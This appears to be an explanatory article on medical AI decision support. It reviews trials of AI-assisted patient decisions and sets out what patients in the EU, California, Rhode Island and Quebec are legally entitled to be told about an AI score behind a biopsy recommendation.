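In a 2021 trial with 129 knee osteoarthritis patients, Jayakumar and colleagues gave some patients a tool that combined information about the condition, questions about their preferences and an AI estimate of how they would do after surgery. The others received only educational material. Patients who used the tool scored higher on a measure of decision quality that includes their knowledge, and they reported more shared decision-making.

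| Trial | Who was meant to use the prediction | What came with it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA-AI | Doctors, if they opened the page | A list of contributing factors | No more conversations about options |
| Manz and colleagues | Clinicians | Reminders and comparisons with colleagues | More conversations about serious illness |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | Patients and surgeons | Information and questions about preferences | Better decisions and more sharing |

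Patients in the knee trial received the AI's output directly, but they also answered questions about what mattered to them, which the comparison group didn't do. The questions alone could have improved their conversations with the surgeon, so the trial doesn't show that AI works when patients receive its output directly. To find out what the AI estimate added, researchers would have to give both groups the information and the questions, and only one group the estimate. The trials also involved different diseases and decisions, so the design of the tools can't account for every difference in their results.

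When patients get a decision tool may matter as much as how it is designed. The knee patients Gould and colleagues interviewed said that by the time they saw a surgeon, they thought surgery was their only option. A tool that compares surgery with other treatments may do little for someone who has stopped considering the alternatives.

### The experiment patients still need

None of these trials gave patients a wrong recommendation to see whether an explanation would help them question it, even though the main argument for explaining software to patients is that it would let them protect themselves. Even the quality of the shared decision gets little attention. Di Palma and colleagues found that only a minority of their 21 sources measured it directly, while many looked at accuracy, workload or people's opinions.

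Researchers couldn't ethically give real patients advice they knew to be wrong, but they could simulate consultations. People who had recently had a lung scan could meet an actor playing a radiologist, discuss a case like the woman's and choose between a biopsy and a repeat scan. In half the cases, the recommendation would rest on an error that a patient could find, such as a false smoking history or an accuracy figure for men quoted to a woman. Half the participants in each group would receive an explanation, and the rest would hear only the recommendation.

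Suppose 20% of participants would question a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and the researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 35%. With the usual 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 136

Four groups would require 544 people. This is many more than PRIMA-AI recruited, but far fewer than Genc and colleagues found online.

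The groups given correct recommendations are essential because an explanation that made patients suspicious of everything would lead more of them to question bad advice, but would also lead some to refuse care they need. The researchers should report separately how often participants challenged right and wrong recommendations, as good studies of clinicians do, and record whether the radiologist reconsidered after a challenge.

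## What the law entitles a patient to be told

A patient can challenge a wrong recommendation only if she knows enough to see what is wrong with it. A good radiologist will tell her what she needs to know whether or not the law requires it, so legal rights matter most when a hospital would rather not answer. As of October 2026, in Germany, California and Rhode Island, the woman with the nodule could get a copy of her records, and her doctors would have to tell her the main risks of a biopsy. She would have no clear right in any of the three to an explanation of why the software scored her nodule 0.55.

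### Four separate duties

Laws on medical AI impose several duties that people easily confuse. A hospital may have to disclose that it uses AI, explain a decision, or keep a human decision-maker. The developer may have to inform the professional who uses its software. Meeting one of these duties doesn't meet the others. For example, a hospital that tells patients it uses AI to read scans still hasn't explained why one of them was sent for a biopsy. Similarly, a developer doesn't inform patients by telling radiologists in a manual how often its alarms are wrong.

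In the European Union, the duties come mainly from two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which for a patient is usually the hospital. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and divides the duties between the developer and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

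| Duty | Main EU rule | Who owes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospital | Patient | When it collects or obtains her data, if software alone will decide |
| Disclose the use of AI | AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Patient | When a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about her |
| Explain | GDPR, Article 15 | Hospital | Patient | When she asks, if software alone decided |
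| Explain | AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital | Patient | When she asks, if the system is listed in Annex III |
| Keep a human decision-maker | GDPR, Article 22 | Hospital | Patient | Before any significant decision, unless an exception applies |
| Inform the professional | AI Act, Article 13 | Developer | Hospital and its staff | When it supplies a high-risk system |

The woman's nodule software doesn't decide alone and isn't in Annex III. Only the rule in the last row clearly applies to it, and under that rule the information goes to someone other than her.

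### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on the same test, so both rights depend on who or what made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to settle that question in a dispute about a loan.

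SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

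In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU rejected that last argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency would not have to give the customer an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

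The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody complains. The article exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Because the conditions are stricter for health data, a hospital that wanted its software to decide alone would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals normally process health data on the ground that they need it to treat the patient, but that ground isn't enough here. The hospital would also have to safeguard the patient's rights, including by letting her ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result.

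OQ's case involved an agency, a lender and a customer, whereas a hospital often both runs the software and employs the radiologist. A biopsy also needs the patient's agreement, while a bank can refuse a loan without asking anyone. The reasoning in that case can still apply to a hospital, because a recommendation that always follows the alarm affects a patient's care even if she is free to turn it down.

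### How a clinician's involvement can remove the patient's claim

Suppose eye-screening software clears two patients. The first patient's result goes straight to her, while a doctor opens the second patient's file for five seconds and signs it. The first patient has a good argument that software alone made a significant decision about her, since it may be a year before anyone looks at her eyes again. The second may have no right to an explanation, even though the signature changed nothing about her care.

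This rule makes some sense, because if a doctor has really considered the case, the patient can ask the doctor for reasons and doesn't need them from a program. But the GDPR takes away her claim to an explanation of the software without giving her a claim to the doctor's reasons, which she has to look for in the law on consent. A hospital can also exploit the rule by adding a human who does very little.

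The SCHUFA judgment limits this tactic, because a score can count as the decision even when a person acts on it. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Whoever reviews the result needs the authority and competence to change it.

It is hard for the patient to prove that the review was empty, because the radiologists and the software may agree simply because both are right. A better test is how often the radiologists change their minds after first disagreeing with the software. Suppose the hospital's radiologists record an opinion before they open the score. Of the 140 patients with alarms, they first wanted to repeat the scan for 60, and after seeing the alarm they changed to a biopsy for 57 of those. Switching 95% of the time looks much like a bank refusing a loan after almost every low score.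 If they had switched for only 15 of the 60, a court would probably conclude that they were making their own decisions. The CJEU gave no percentage, so the law is unclear for a wide range of rates in between.

Only the hospital has these records, and many hospitals won't have recorded a first opinion. A patient might therefore need to know how the decision was made before she can show that she has a right to that information.

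The woman with the nodule almost certainly doesn't meet the legal test, because her radiologist chose a biopsy before seeing the score. She loses little, since the score didn't change the advice. An explanation of the alarm matters most to a patient whose radiologist wanted to wait but changed course after seeing the alarm and thinking seriously about it. However, her claim to an explanation gets weaker the more seriously the radiologist considered the alarm.

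### What a hospital would have to explain

The leading judgment on what a hospital would have to tell a patient if it let software decide alone concerns a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It refused to say more, citing trade secrecy. According to the Austrian court, the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

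The Austrian court's appointed expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

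In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, mainly so that they can contest the decision. Even if the process is complex, the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because the person couldn't follow either.

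If the nodule formula alone decided who got a biopsy, the hospital couldn't just send the woman an equation for her log-odds. It could tell her that the software used her nodule's diameter, its spiky edge and her smoking history, and that with a smooth edge her score would have been 0.31, too low to raise an alarm. In a credit case, the CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation of this kind, but it didn't say that one would be enough in every case.

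An opaque image model is a harder case because the explanation has to describe what the controller "actually applied", which seems to require it to be faithful to the model as well as clear. A heat map that wrongly shows what influenced the model would then fail, however easy it was to read. If nobody can produce a faithful explanation, a hospital that lets the model decide alone may be unable to meet its duty to explain. The court didn't decide this, but its judgment gives patients a reasonable basis for arguing it.

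Developers will often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that the controller must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. A patient may therefore still not get the whole explanation. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

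This right mostly entitles a patient to an explanation of the model. In the judgment, the CJEU doesn't discuss how often a system is wrong and says little about the alternatives to the system's decision. A patient could receive everything the CJEU described without learning that 79 of every 100 alarms for women are false.

### Article 86 and the diagnosis it leaves out

The text of Article 86 of the AI Act is narrower than its heading, which refers to a "right to explanation of individual decision-making". People sometimes claim, based on this article, that the Act gives patients a right to have AI diagnoses explained.

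According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, the right applies under these conditions:

- The deployer took a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system.
- The system is listed in Annex III, apart from point 2 of that list.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her similarly significantly.
- She considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

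She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This is closer to an explanation of the decision than of the model. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a radiologist's involvement would not defeat the claim, though it can under the GDPR.

The condition about Annex III excludes the woman. A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it has a use listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under the safety laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Diagnostic software normally qualifies in the second way, because Annex I includes the EU's regulation on medical devices and Annex III does not list diagnosis. The nodule software can therefore be high-risk and subject to demanding rules on testing and oversight, but Article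 86 gives the patient no right to have its output explained.

This didn't change in 2026. Manufacturers had asked lawmakers to move the AI requirements for medical technology into the separate laws on medical devices. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reported that they didn't succeed and that medical technology stays subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements apply to a patient's scan through Annex I, so keeping them doesn't strengthen her right to an explanation.

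The two European laws together leave a gap:

| | Software alone decides, or its score is decisive | A person really decides, with help from software |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that isn't in Annex III | Explanation under the GDPR | No explanation under either law |
| A health use listed in Annex III | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |

Most clinical decision support belongs in the top right cell. Only the GDPR appears in the bottom left cell because Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right.

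The European consumer organisation BEUC successfully campaigned for Article 86 and wants it read generously. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR should carry over, so that an explanation must tell people enough to complain or sue. It also argues that deployers should explain decisions without waiting for a request and give reasons if they refuse one. These are good proposals, and the first follows from the purpose of the right. But BEUC is not quite right that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR. The GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved", while Article 86 refers to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision. Even a generous reading of Article 86 also can't add diagnosis to Annex III.

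### The health uses that Annex III does list

Some patients will be able to use Article 86. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out the relevant part of Annex III, which covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. That part also covers credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise emergency patients.

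The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that suggest where the boundaries are, although they are guidance and a court could disagree. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening cases, as the Copenhagen software did for cardiac arrests. A caller who thought such a program had delayed an ambulance could ask what part it played, even though a human dispatcher made the decision.

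The Commission includes emergency department software that prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment medical acts or diagnostic functions". This boundary is odd because it is hard to decide which patients are most urgently ill without assessing them. A system might also be a medical device and have a use listed in Annex III, as the 2026 amendments to the Act expressly recognise. Article 86 does not exclude such a system, so a patient could argue that the article applies to it.

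Whether a background score is on the list depends on how the authority uses it. The European Commission includes software that suggests whom to invite for a mammogram if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. It leaves out software that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided nobody uses the output to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access.

If a public authority decided who may have a lung scan using the program that invites smokers for them, a woman wrongly recorded as a non-smoker could ask for an explanation. She would first have to know about the program. Article 26 of the Act should help, because it requires deployers to tell people when a listed system makes or assists a decision about them. But a similar program that a private hospital uses to rank its own patients is probably not on the list.

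Several decisions that matter to patients are also outside it. Software that an insurer uses to price health policies is covered, but software that checks whether a claim is valid is not. The Commission also leaves out programs that schedule appointments or estimate healing times to manage hospital beds. A program that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt if the official has to review the relevant information in the reports. An omission from the summary could still affect the patient's benefits if the official doesn't read the reports carefully.

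### New dates for the AI Act

Patients will have to wait even for these uses, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for medical devices and other products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

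The right to an explanation in Article 86 is arguably already in force. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't support this reading, since it lists the rules for Annex III systems as a whole under December 2027, but the timeline is only a summary.

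A transitional rule weakens this right in practice. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers every system in use today. A patient who asked for an explanation in October 2026 would probably hear that the Act doesn't yet apply to the program, and a program that never changes much could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. This deadline matters for health services because the part of Annex III about eligibility for care concerns public authorities.

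### Information for the professional

The AI Act gives the radiologist more information than it gives the patient. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. For nodule software, this should include any known difference in performance between women and men. The patient has no matching right to see the instructions, so she learns about the difference only if the radiologist reads them and tells her. Article 13 doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

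In the United States, a professional's ability to check clinical software affects whether the FDA regulates it. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, describes how developers can make this review possible, such as by providing a plain description of the software's logic, the data behind it and its test results.

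The woman's software analyses a scan, so it counts as a device however well anyone explains its output. If the radiologist measured the nodule herself and typed the figures into the formula, the software would no longer analyse an image, and she could check every step of the calculation. It might then be exempt from FDA review if it also met the other conditions. The exemption is sensible when a doctor can catch the errors. But it requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for the output, without requiring her to do so, and many radiologists in experiments followed wrong suggestions about images they could see for themselves. These rules also don't give the patient a right to the information.

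### State laws, a federal draft and Quebec

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must say that AI generated it and tell the patient how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message first. An AI-written letter that says "your scan shows a nodule" would need the notice if the hospital sent it automatically, but not if a doctor had reviewed it, even quickly. A clinician's involvement also removes the patient's claim in Europe, but the claim there is to an explanation rather than a notice.

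AB 3030 also applies only to messages, so it doesn't cover a program that scores a scan. California enacted another law, AB 1979, in September 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. Patients who have scans after that may want to check whether it entitles them to be told more.

Rhode Island's 2026 notice law covers only software that takes notes. It may help a patient who doesn't want a program to record her, but note-taking is the use of AI least likely to affect a choice between a biopsy and a repeat scan.

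At the federal level, the PATIENT AI Act was only a discussion draft in October 2026, so patients can't rely on it.

Quebec's law on health and social services information covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The organisation must tell the person that it made the decision this way. If asked, it must also tell them what information it used, the reasons for the decision, the main factors and parameters behind it, and that they can have wrong information corrected. The person must have a chance to put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. Quebec wrote this right to an explanation into the statute, while Europeans needed a court judgment to establish that the GDPR contains a similar one. Like the GDPR right, Quebec's applies only when the software decides alone, so it wouldn't help the woman whose radiologist read her scan.

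### What she could demand in three places

In Germany, the GDPR entitles the woman to a copy of her personal data whether or not a decision was automated. This should include her scan, the radiologist's report and, if the hospital stored it, the score of 0.55. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU treated a company's credit profile of a person as data that person could access, and a medical score seems no different. If the software used a wrong smoking history, she can have that corrected.

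The patient can't demand an explanation of the score under the GDPR, because the radiologist made the decision. She can't demand one under Article 86 of the AI Act either, because the software isn't listed in Annex III. If the hospital let the software send patients home without a radiologist's review, she could ask for an explanation, request human intervention and contest the result.

German medical law helps her more with the biopsy itself. The Civil Code requires the person treating her to explain what is essential to her consent, including the risks of the procedure, how necessary and suitable it is, and any real alternatives. The radiologist therefore has to mention the repeat scan if it is a reasonable option. The Code doesn't mention software, but a patient whose biopsy was proposed only because of an alarm could argue that the alarm's reliability is essential to her decision.

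In California, she can get copies of her records under federal privacy rules, and these should include the score if the hospital keeps it among the records it uses to make decisions about her. AB 3030 doesn't entitle her to anything when the radiologist explains the result in person. If she got an automatic AI-written summary through the hospital's website, it would have to carry the notice and tell her how to contact a person. She could ask that person about the nodule software, but AB 3030 wouldn't require them to explain it.

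In Rhode Island, she has the same federal right to her records. The state's notice law would apply if a program took notes during her appointment, but it wouldn't require anyone to tell her that another program had flagged her nodule.

In all three places, the figure she can most easily get is her own score of 0.55, which overstates her risk of cancer. The 21% figure for women would correct it, but that comes from other patients' results, so it isn't part of her data or her records, and a request for copies won't produce it. She has to ask the radiologist for it, and if the radiologist won't answer, her best legal argument is that she can't give informed consent to the biopsy without it.
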